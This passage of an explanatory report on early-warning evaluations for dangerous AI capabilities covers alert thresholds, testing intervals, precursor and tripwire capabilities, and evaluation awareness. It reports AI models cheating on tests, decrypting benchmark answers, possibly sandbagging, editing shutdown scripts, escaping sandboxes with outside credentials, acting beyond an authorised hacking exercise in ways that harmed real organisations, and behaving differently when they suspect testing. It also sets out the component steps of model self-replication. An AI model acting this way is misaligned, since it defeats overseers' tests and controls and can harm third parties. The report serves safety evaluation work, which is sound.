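The premise chain breaks *p* into links, and in the earlier example a finding that the system was capable doubled *p* from 0.01 to 0.02. With *L* = 100 and *c* = 12, that finding raises the expected loss from 1 to 2, which is still less than the cost of responding. The test is therefore worth nothing in this case, even though it can double the estimated risk, because neither result would change the decision.

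If the loss is now 1,000, the expected loss is 10 before the test and 20 if the system proves capable, so that finding makes a response worthwhile. If *x* is the chance that a given link holds, a perfect and timely test of it is worth *pL* − *xc*, as long as this is positive and the developer would otherwise have proceeded. That comes to 4 for capability, where *x* is 0.5, and 7.6 for inclination, where *x* is 0.2. A test is worth more when the link is less likely to hold, because the developer can more often rule out the danger without having to respond.

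On these figures, propensity evaluations look like the better investment, but only if they detect enough of the badly inclined systems. With imperfect tests, the value becomes *s*(*qpL* − *xc*) − (1 − *x*)*fc*. If both tests have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and the response is in time, a capability evaluation that detects 80% of capable systems is worth 2.6. A propensity evaluation that detects only 30% of badly inclined systems, because the others recognise the honeypot, is worth 1.32. It would have to detect about 47% to match the capability evaluation.

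Even this calculation probably overstates the value of propensity evaluations, because the links aren't independent and the test may most often miss the systems that are hardest to stop. The case for starting with capability evaluations therefore depends on how good current tests are, and better propensity tests could reverse it.

Tests of opportunity and stopping can find problems that are cheap to fix. If testers find that an agent could send files out through a forgotten connection, the developer can close the connection, which costs far less than pausing a training run. A test that leads to a cheap repair can be worth running even when *p* is small.

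### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one test and one decision, but developers test repeatedly, and each false alarm may weaken the response to the next warning. Tornado warnings provide some evidence of this. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes caused more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. The size of the effect may differ between householders deciding whether to shelter and a developer's safety staff. But the finding is a reason to count the harm from a false alarm as greater than *c*, which weakens the case for the rough early test.

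A warning may also have no effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that other priorities may override accurate results. If the developer acts on only half of the test's warnings, whether true or false, the test is worth half as much.

The answer also depends on whose loss *L* is. If the developer would bear a fifth of a loss of 100 and counts only that share, the test in the first example is worth 1.6*q* − 2.04 to the developer, which is negative even if the response is always in time. If the response is always in time, the same test is worth 5.96 to everyone together. A company can therefore correctly calculate that acting on a warning isn't in its own interest, even though the public would gain a great deal from the response.

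The formula also treats *q* as unrelated to how dangerous the system is. A system that speeds up AI research both raises the potential loss and shortens the lead time, so an average *q* overstates the chance of responding in time when the potential loss is greatest. The formula assumes that a response prevents either all of the loss or none of it, although a late response may still limit the damage. The cost of running the test must also be subtracted from the result.

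### Indicators that would change forecasters' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute studied the value of early signs by asking people what would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The 11 sceptics included nine superforecasters, generalists with an excellent forecasting record. The 11 concerned participants were all experts on the subject.

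The participants worked for eight weeks in April and May 2023. With the researchers, they produced about 250 ideas for indicators, most due to resolve by 2030. They spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of the resulting questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated the chance of the event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers calculated the risk if it didn't. By the end, the median estimate of the risk was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned.

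One of the four longer questions was about an early-warning evaluation. The question was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could devise effective strategies for replicating autonomously, acquire resources effectively and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The table gives the median answers.

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding by the end of 2030 | 25% | 1% |
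| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 after such a finding | 25% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 without one | 22.8% | 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a column doesn't describe any one person.

For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, some version of this question would reduce their disagreement more than any other question due by 2030. For the median pair, it would close only about one percentage point of the 22.7-point gap, or about 5%. Most of that reduction would come from concerned participants becoming slightly less worried if METR found nothing.

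A positive result would change the concerned group's views surprisingly little. Some thought it would mean dangerous systems were coming sooner, but others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the abilities in time. One sceptic argued that a model might only barely have the three abilities, that having them in the real world was different from using them to harm people, and that a positive result would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

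Rosenberg and colleagues also use the term "value of information", but they measure how far an answer is expected to move someone's belief, whereas Howard's measure depends on whether the answer changes a decision. Suppose everyone agreed that some protective measure was justified if the risk exceeded 0.5%. The median concerned participant would want the measure whatever METR found, so the finding would have no value for that decision. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, and they would now support the measure. An evaluation can therefore be useful for deciding on a response even if it does little to reduce disagreement, as long as it can persuade the people who would otherwise proceed.

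These figures record what two small groups believed in spring 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, and are little evidence of how good the indicators are. In 2026, METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly start rogue deployments but not make them highly robust, which seems to fall short of the question's third condition. The institute acknowledges that its indicators are probably correlated, to an unknown degree. Several alarming results in the same year might therefore justify a much smaller change of mind than adding their separate figures would suggest.

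McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better indicators in a companion study, *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, had eight superforecasters rate them, and compared 13 of them with 10 popular questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, although with eight raters that figure is very uncertain.

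The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and draw an ineffectual response. The answer would resolve an expected 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. A question about developers having to disable an expensive AI system after it sought power, for example by spreading itself or taking control of financial accounts, would resolve 1.6%. Superforecasters tended to favour such concrete harms, while experts gave more weight to advanced capabilities and to whether AI systems had the intended goals. The superforecasters' preference is reasonable for predicting extinction, but mass deaths are a poor trigger for a response meant to prevent them. By the time the deaths occurred, an irreversible decision would probably already have been made, and *q* would be close to zero for that harm.

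## Choosing what to measure as a warning sign

A good warning sign appears early enough before the danger to leave time for a response. It should also be something a system must have to become dangerous, because otherwise a system could become dangerous without showing it. Evaluators must be able to measure it at a reasonable cost, and the measurement must still separate stronger systems from weaker ones near the alert threshold.

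A warning sign should distinguish between models and appear before they become dangerous, but these requirements conflict. A model almost certainly has to be able to write simple code before it can copy itself, but every leading model has had that ability for years, so testing for it no longer distinguishes between them. Evaluators could instead stage a full rehearsal in which a model tries to copy itself to an outside server and keep the copy running. That would distinguish between models very well, but a model that passed would already be dangerous, so a useful sign falls somewhere between these two tests.

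### The assumptions behind a precursor

A precursor is an ability that a model acquires on the way to a dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers use precursors to forecast the risks of future models. Evaluators work out how a future system could cause harm, identify the abilities it would acquire first, design tasks that measure those abilities and try to get current models to do the tasks. If a model succeeds, the developer stops until it has taken sufficient precautions. Otherwise the developer continues, which is safe only if seven assumptions hold.

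| Assumption | Can anyone justify it for autonomous systems? |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way the next models could cause harm | No |
| The tasks are a good measure of the precursors | Unclear how |
| A model must have the precursors before it can have the dangerous ability | Not rigorously, at present |
| Evaluators have drawn out the precursors fully | Unclear how |
| The gap between precursor and danger is large enough to catch the precursor in time | No |
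| Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | Not yet, because nobody has a track record |

Evaluators can easily be wrong in assuming that a dangerous ability requires a particular precursor. For example, they might decide that a model can't self-replicate until it can pass the identity checks of a company that rents out computers, but a model could instead persuade a person to open the account for it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities predictably come before others, but they know of no good general method for establishing the order. They are especially doubtful about autonomous systems, which may find ways to do harm that no human would think of.

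Even a necessary precursor gives no warning if the danger follows too closely. In their second paper, Barnett and Thiergart set out three cases, which are easiest to compare by effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). Suppose a developer tests its models at 4, 16, 64 and 256 units of effective compute, and the precursor appears at 10.

- **Enough gap.** The dangerous ability appears at 100. The test at 16 detects the precursor, and effective compute can still grow about sixfold before the danger arrives.
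- **Tests too rare.** The dangerous ability appears at 14. The test at 4 finds nothing, and by the test at 16 the model is already dangerous. A test at 12 would have given a warning, though a short one.
- **No warning period.** The dangerous ability appears at 14 without the precursor having appeared first. One underlying improvement may have produced both at once, or the precursor may never have been necessary. An extra test at 12 finds nothing.

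An evaluator who has seen only the clean result at 4 can't tell which of these cases applies. The gap can also close without new training, because better scaffolding or prompting can bring out the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers should probably run such tests even when they can't justify the assumptions, but shouldn't use the results to argue that a system is safe. They want regulators to halt development of high-risk systems if the justifications are inadequate. Since they think hardly any of the assumptions can be justified for autonomy, that rule would probably now halt most work on the most advanced models.

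### Precursor and tripwire capabilities

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes dividing the route to a dangerous ability into many smaller steps. It defines a precursory capability as a skill without which the dangerous action would be impossible, and it arranges these skills in zones, from basic ones to those closest to an unacceptable risk. For self-replication, the zones might run from operating a remote computer, through renting one and copying large files to it, to keeping a copy of the model running after somebody tries to remove it.

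Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about each precursory capability as soon as they found it, before releasing the model. The institutes would alert one another and guard the information more closely as the skills came nearer to the danger. Each zone could also trigger its own protective measures, giving a developer several chances to respond. Missing one zone would then matter less if the next was still some way off. However, the "but for" definition assumes that the skills are necessary, and Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can rigorously justify that assumption.

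*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a tripwire capability as one that could pose a catastrophic risk without strong protection. It therefore marks the danger threshold, not the alert threshold. Karnofsky looks for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon, have a plausible route to harm on the scale of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and would take difficult measures to make safe. He also wants the description to be precise enough to guide the design of a test.

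Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, even if it would be difficult and costly. For AI that helps amateurs make biological weapons, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task of similar difficulty. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical way to show this would remain. He therefore thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and act.

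The limit eval also helps evaluators choose proxy tests that take fewer resources to run. If they can argue that a model must be able to pass the proxy before it can pass the limit eval, failing the proxy is evidence that the model isn't yet dangerous. Evaluators still have to defend this claim, but they can check it against a specific task. If a model fails the proxy but passes the limit eval, the proxy is an unreliable warning sign.

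Karnofsky calls his list a sketch and gives brief reasoning for each item. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Only one of his six tripwires, AI research, directly concerns autonomy. He doesn't include self-replication, although he suggests planning, coordination and evasion of oversight as possible additions.

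### Skills needed for self-replication

The best-known test of component skills for self-replication is RepliBench, published in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It divides self-replication into obtaining money and computers, copying the model's weights out of the developer's system, setting up the copy elsewhere and keeping it running. With ten attempts at each task, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions were counted. The models still had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably.

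Testing the steps of a task separately gives earlier warning than testing the whole task. If self-replication takes four independent steps and a model succeeds at each half the time, it completes all four in only about 6% of attempts. At 80% per step, it completes all four 41% of the time, and at 95% per step, 81% of the time. An evaluator who tested only the full sequence would see a success rate near zero for a long time, then a steep rise.

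The calculation also shows how a moderate score can mislead. A model that scores 50% on every component looks far from success, but it may be able to retry failed steps or learn what it lacks while working. Barnett and Thiergart warn that even a system that narrowly fails every component task could reach the required level this way. Conversely, a score that allows ten attempts overstates the danger when one failed attempt would alert the operators.

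Component skills are useful for deciding when an agent may have access to outside computers, because each skill suggests a way to block it. They are less useful for predicting when agents will become dangerously autonomous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, so the easier RepliBench tasks probably no longer separate the leading models. In early 2026, METR found that agents couldn't make rogue deployments highly robust, which suggests that persistence is now the component to watch.

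### How time horizon stops being readable

Time horizon is easier to extrapolate than a collection of separate skills because it puts very different models on one scale, but it is less closely tied to any particular danger. A model doesn't need to be capable of a week's work to copy itself out of a badly secured system in an hour, and one that can write software for a week may still be unable to keep a copy running. An evaluator who sets an alert threshold in hours therefore needs a separate argument that a model at that threshold is close to being dangerous.

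The scale also has a ceiling. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. Any test becomes worse at distinguishing systems once they pass nearly all of it. Suppose one model has twice the odds of success of another on every task in a set of 100. If the weaker model passes 50 tasks, the stronger one passes about 67, a difference that is easy to detect. If the weaker one passes 98, the stronger one passes about 99, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference of one task.

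Near the ceiling, scoring decisions can affect an estimate more than the model's ability does. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting a cheated run as a failure always gives a lower figure than counting it as a success, but neither is clearly right. The model didn't do the task, so the run doesn't show that it could, but it might have done the task honestly if no shortcut had been available.

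If a developer's alert threshold were 40 hours, the model would already have passed it on the highest two figures. On the lowest, the developer would have about seven months left if horizons double every four months. At that rate, the full range, from 11.3 to 270 hours, corresponds to more than 18 months of progress. A developer should therefore decide how to count cheating before it sees the results. If the plausible methods give figures on both sides of the threshold, it should no longer rely on the test for reassurance.

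A model can also cheat on a test of knowledge or skill when it works out which test it is taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. Its correct answers in those cases were not evidence of search skill, although decrypting them showed a different and possibly more worrying ability. A model could also deliberately underperform on a capability test, which would lower its score without making it less dangerous.

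### Measures of AI research

Karnofsky gives two reasons why skill at AI research may be an early sign of wider research ability as well as a danger in itself. Developers have a strong incentive to train their models for AI research, and it involves quick experiments with little physical work. A model might therefore be able to automate AI research before research in most other fields. Skill at AI research would be a poor early sign of self-replication, though, because a model could learn to copy itself long before it was good at designing experiments.

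Evaluators can measure this ability by giving models tasks taken from the work of AI researchers. These tasks are close to the danger they want to predict, but realistic ones can take months and a lot of computing power. If the danger is already near, a test that takes three months uses up three months of lead time. Shorter tasks give quicker results, but a model may master them before it has the judgement to run a research programme.

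There are signs that this is happening. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's assessment from Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that the model solved a clear majority of research tasks that each represented about a month of unpublished academic work. It also nearly completed a long internal task, where previous models had solved around half to three quarters. Yet METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's AI research, though it was uncertain. If METR is right, one of Anthropic's internal tests has almost stopped distinguishing between models before any model has reached the dangerous capability.

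The alternative is to measure whether AI progress is speeding up. Karnofsky's tripwire includes a dramatic acceleration over the pace of 2022 to 2024, whatever the mechanism. This covers the possibility that models could speed up research without working the way human researchers do, which task-based tests could miss. But an acceleration has to continue for some time before anyone can distinguish it from ordinary variation. In a stock-market filing that thezvi quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that it has previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had occurred.

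Research tasks are therefore the better basis for an alert threshold, while measured acceleration is more useful for checking whether it was set correctly. Anthropic's own measure of how much of its research AI leads falls between them, since it records what models already do at work. For self-replication, component skills are better signs because they are closer to the danger. Time horizon can help estimate dates for either danger while models are still well below the ceiling.

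### Propensity signs in weak models

A bad tendency can appear years before a model can do serious harm with it. For example, a weak agent might try to edit its shutdown script but edit the wrong file. People who worry about such behaviour think the tendency may persist as the model's skills improve. Sceptics answer that the agent was probably confused about its instructions or following a cue in an artificial scenario, and that developers will train later models differently.

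Both interpretations are reasonable given a single test, but evaluators can narrow the disagreement by changing the scenario. If the agent stops editing the script when told clearly that it must allow the shutdown, confusion is the more likely explanation. If the editing continues across differently worded scenarios and successive models, confusion becomes harder to defend as the explanation.

Good behaviour in a weak model is much less informative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation, the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale. For instance, a tendency to seek more permissions might appear only when a model can plan far enough ahead to see why they would be useful. Testing a model that can't plan that far ahead would not reveal the tendency.

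### Strong models that recognise the test

Propensity tests of strong models are more obviously relevant, but the models are more likely to recognise them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model on 9 November, with stricter safeguards in Fable. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, both versions voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

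The system card also covers a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript of an automated behaviour audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had apparently shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of the direction or size of this effect on the model's behaviour.

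Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The model may have become better behaved or better at recognising a trap. Better trap recognition is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, with an awareness score close to that of Mythos 5.1. But the awareness scores come from a different set of tests, so the comparison is rough.

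A small experiment suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can have a large effect on its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a honeypot in which models often cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The experiment used one environment, and telling a model it is being tested may affect it differently from letting it guess.

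Awareness of being evaluated can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of respecting warnings and in similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

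The models' success depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. In the latter case, they may have mistaken the warning for one of those instructions. The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately and covered just six models, but it is still a good reason not to correct for test awareness by assuming that every model is worse than it looks.

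### Why propensity tests are worth running early

The best argument for starting early is that a propensity test doesn't remain usable for long. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. In peralice's experiment, the honeypot gave a fairly stable reading for Fable 5.1 but not for Fable 5.2. An evaluator who had waited for the stronger model would have had no earlier result to compare it with.

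Early results also give developers time to investigate a tendency while the model can do little damage. Testing several generations of models can show whether a fix lasted, which a single test before release can't. Evaluators should keep some scenarios unchanged so that results remain comparable, and build new ones as models learn to recognise the old. A bad result in a weak model is rarely enough to justify an expensive response, but it can justify closer testing and tighter permissions for the next model.

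Evaluators can also look for bad tendencies in the records of capability tests that weren't designed to provoke them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Although the exercise was designed to measure skill, it gave clear evidence of what the model would do without permission. It also harmed outsiders, so a developer using this approach should isolate the exercise from real systems.

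The most realistic evidence comes from ordinary use, where the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study much less often mentioned being evaluated. But a developer can collect this evidence only after giving the model real work, and giving an autonomous system real work may already be the irreversible decision. The developer can start with work that requires few permissions and widen them gradually. Limiting permissions reduces the harm the model can do, but it also makes the developer less likely to see that the model would do harm if it could.

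## Setting the safety buffer and the testing interval

Once evaluators have chosen a warning sign, they must decide how far below the danger threshold to set the alert and how often to test. They have to make these decisions together, because a developer that tests less often needs an earlier alert.

### Deriving the alert threshold

Suppose a model scores just below the alert threshold. Nobody gets a warning, and the developer's models keep improving until the next test, while evaluators run that test and confirm the result, and while the developer puts protective measures in place. The safety buffer has to cover all of that progress, plus the elicitation gap, since the model could already do more than the first test showed.

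If the measured ability doubles at a steady pace, the rule is

alert threshold = danger threshold ÷ (*e* × 2^(*m*/*t*))

where *e* is the allowance for the elicitation gap, *m* is the number of months to cover and *t* is the doubling time in months.

For illustration, suppose the danger threshold is a 160-hour time horizon, about four weeks of full-time work. The developer tests every 3 months, needs 1 month to test and confirm, and needs 4 months to respond, so *m* is 8. Its evaluators assume that the model can do tasks twice as long as its measured horizon, so *e* is 2. If horizons double every 4 months, they quadruple in 8 months. Multiplying this growth by *e* gives a buffer of a factor of 8, so the alert belongs at 160/8, or 20 hours.

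The table follows the least favourable case, in which a model only just escapes the alert.

| Month | Event | Measured horizon | Horizon with full elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A test finds the model just under the alert threshold | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| 3 | The next test begins | 34 hours | 67 hours |
| 4 | Evaluators confirm the warning | 40 hours | 80 hours |
| 8 | The developer completes its response | 80 hours | 160 hours |

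An eightfold buffer is three doublings. The response and the elicitation allowance account for one each, the testing interval for three quarters of one, and the test itself for the remaining quarter. Testing more often can therefore save at most three quarters of a doubling, so even a developer that tested continuously would need its alert at 34 hours. Doubling the elicitation allowance to 4 would lower the alert to 10 hours, as would a response that took four months longer.

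The next table varies the interval and the pace, and keeps everything else the same.

| Testing interval | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 44 hours | 28 hours | 19 hours |
| 3 months | 36 hours | 20 hours | 12 hours |
| 6 months | 27 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours |

The rule works equally well for effective compute or any other measure that grows at a roughly constant rate, but it doesn't help when a single improvement produces both the warning sign and the danger.

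### Which doubling time to use

The doubling times come mostly from METR. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time depends heavily on where the series starts.

| Models included | Doubling time | Alert threshold in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 34 hours |
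| Since 2023 | 131 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 12 hours |

METR rounds the 196 days to seven months, and with seven calendar months the alert is at 36 hours. For the series since 2023, METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which puts the alert between 17 and 28 hours. METR gives no interval for the series since 2024, which has the fewest models.

The alert threshold also depends on the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would put the threshold at 17 hours. Replacing some of the tasks lowered it by five hours, though some of that difference could be noise. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend.

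Forecasts of the pace have been too slow at least once. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff admits that forecasts only a month old already felt much too conservative. By contrast, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets. The four-month figure that Newsroom America relayed late in 2026 is slower than 89 days but much faster than seven months.

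Four months is a reasonable central estimate, but a developer facing an irreversible decision has good reason to plan for a shorter figure. If it plans for seven months and the true figure is four, its response can finish more than three months after the model reaches the danger threshold. If it plans for four months and the true figure is seven, the response finishes at least six months early, which wastes money but doesn't cause a loss of control.

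Smooth growth is an approximation. On METR's old tasks, the horizon rose from 114 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to 289 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.5, a factor of about 2.5. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true jump could have been smaller or larger. A developer that expects jumps of this size between tests should allow for a factor of 2.5 instead of the 1.7 that three months of steady growth would give. This lowers the 20-hour alert to about 13 hours.

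A lower alert is also easier to measure. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so an evaluator could not confidently tell whether a model had reached 20 hours. The developer would have to build longer tasks or accept an earlier alert. A 12-hour alert is within the reliable range, but the leading models have probably passed it. Only the lowest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was below 12 hours.

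### How large the elicitation gap is

The allowance of 2 is the least certain number in the example. METR has some evidence on it from running the same five models on the same tasks in two software systems, its own Vivaria and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
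| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The largest difference is a factor of about 1.5, for GPT-4o. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which METR considers reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to scaffolding and prompts. When METR ran three of the models on the new tasks, the differences almost disappeared.

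An allowance of 2 would therefore cover the ordinary difference between two competent set-ups. But the comparison gives only a minimum, because neither set-up was the best anyone could build for a particular model. It also doesn't account for techniques that people will invent after the test. GPT-4 Turbo's score on CyberSecEval 2 jumped after another team improved its scaffolding. There is no clean way to convert that jump into a ratio of time horizons, but assuming a ratio as low as 2 would be risky.

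The right allowance also depends on who will try to get the most out of the model. Google points out that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the company puts into its tests, so its evaluations have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to work harder at that than Google itself, and it can also look at how much its own research has sped up. This is a fair argument for a smaller allowance for AI research, but not for self-replication, where a thief with the weights, or the model itself, might try things the evaluators didn't.

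Measurement error comes on top of the elicitation gap. METR's January 2026 estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes (5.3 hours), with an upper bound of 729 minutes (12.2 hours), or 2.3 times the estimate. On the old tasks, which included fewer long ones, the upper bound was 4.4 times the estimate. Sampling error alone could use up the whole allowance. The simplest remedy is to compare the upper bound with the alert threshold and keep the allowance for elicitation. With a 12-hour threshold, Opus 4.5's upper bound would have just triggered the alert, although its central estimate was well below the threshold.

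### Tests that thin out above the threshold

The rule assumes that a test will detect when a model has passed the alert threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out how often and how late imperfect tests detect this.

Their model puts danger on a single scale, with tests for different levels along it. A system always fails tests for levels above its true level, *y*ₜ, and may or may not pass the ones below. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger, so it can be too low but never too high. The sensitivity *r*(*u*) is the rate at which tests detect danger around level *u*. If the threshold is *y**, the chance that the evaluators have noticed a system beyond it is

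P(detected) = 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y** to *y*ₜ

Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level help the evaluators notice that the system has passed the threshold. If the sensitivity is constant at 2 per step, they have an 86% chance of noticing a system one step past the threshold. At 0.5 per step, the chance is 39%.

Bova and colleagues ran the model on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one step per period. They compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results.

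| Case | More sensitive tests | Less sensitive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity along the whole scale | Average lag of 0.5 steps | Average lag of 1.5 steps; just under 10% of crossings missed |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 | Average lag just under 0.5 steps; about 10% missed | Average lag of 1.27 steps; 40% missed |
| Same drop, but with the threshold above level 6 | Over 80% missed | Over 80% missed |

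The 40% comes from the less sensitive tests, which cover one step at 0.5 and four steps at 0.1. These add up to 0.9, and exp(−0.9) is about 0.41. With a threshold at level 8, only two steps at 0.1 remain, and exp(−0.2) is about 0.82, no matter how good the tests were at lower levels.

The average lag can mislead because it includes only the crossings that somebody notices. For the less sensitive tests, it falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps when coverage gets worse, even though the number of misses quadruples. An evaluator who reported only the lag would therefore appear to have improved the tests.

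Bova and colleagues also tried putting nearly all the testing effort into levels above 6. The average lag rose by about one step, and the evaluators knew very little about how dangerous systems were until the sensitive tests began. The researchers recommend dividing the effort between tests for severe dangers and tests close to the estimated level of current systems.

For a developer with an alert threshold, this means building tests for the range inside the buffer as well as below it. METR has few tasks in roughly the range where they are needed. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of those.

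A developer can also include the lag in the buffer rule. If one step is one doubling of the horizon, an average lag of 0.5 steps moves the 20-hour alert to 14 hours, and a lag of 1.5 steps moves it to 7. A developer that wanted a 95% chance of noticing in time, rather than allowing only for the average lag, would need 1.5 extra doublings with the more sensitive tests and 6 with the less sensitive ones. Six doublings would put the alert at 19 minutes, which leading models passed long ago, so a larger buffer can't make up for weak tests.

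These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't describe any real set of tests. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never raise a false alarm and that danger has only one dimension. They list "motivated reasoning" as a separate problem, in which people under a deadline dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then look for evidence to justify dismissing it.

### What developers have written down

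Google put numbers on its safety buffer in the first version of its framework, in May 2024. It aimed to test whenever effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It would use tests that it was confident a model would pass while still more than a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the danger threshold. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute means a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

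This plan was weak because the buffer was the same size as the testing interval. A model that narrowly missed triggering the alert at one test could reach the danger threshold by the next. Unless the tests gave the alert well before the sixfold mark, there was no time left to run the test or complete a response. Google's promised pause would then begin when the model was already dangerous.

With a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a sixfold buffer would have left a margin of 1.5 times. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that would be about two months of progress. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, uses a fourfold interval and also requires a test at least every six months to catch improvements made after training. If a developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security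 matches the model's abilities, it has to halt further development of its most advanced models.

The template also requires the developer to argue in writing, before each larger training run, that the run won't take the model past a dangerous capability level without the necessary protection. An outside organisation must approve the argument. This requirement partly replaces a fixed buffer, because the developer has to defend a forecast for one particular run. METR describes many of the template's details as illustrative and warns that the measures may not be adequate for the leading AI companies.

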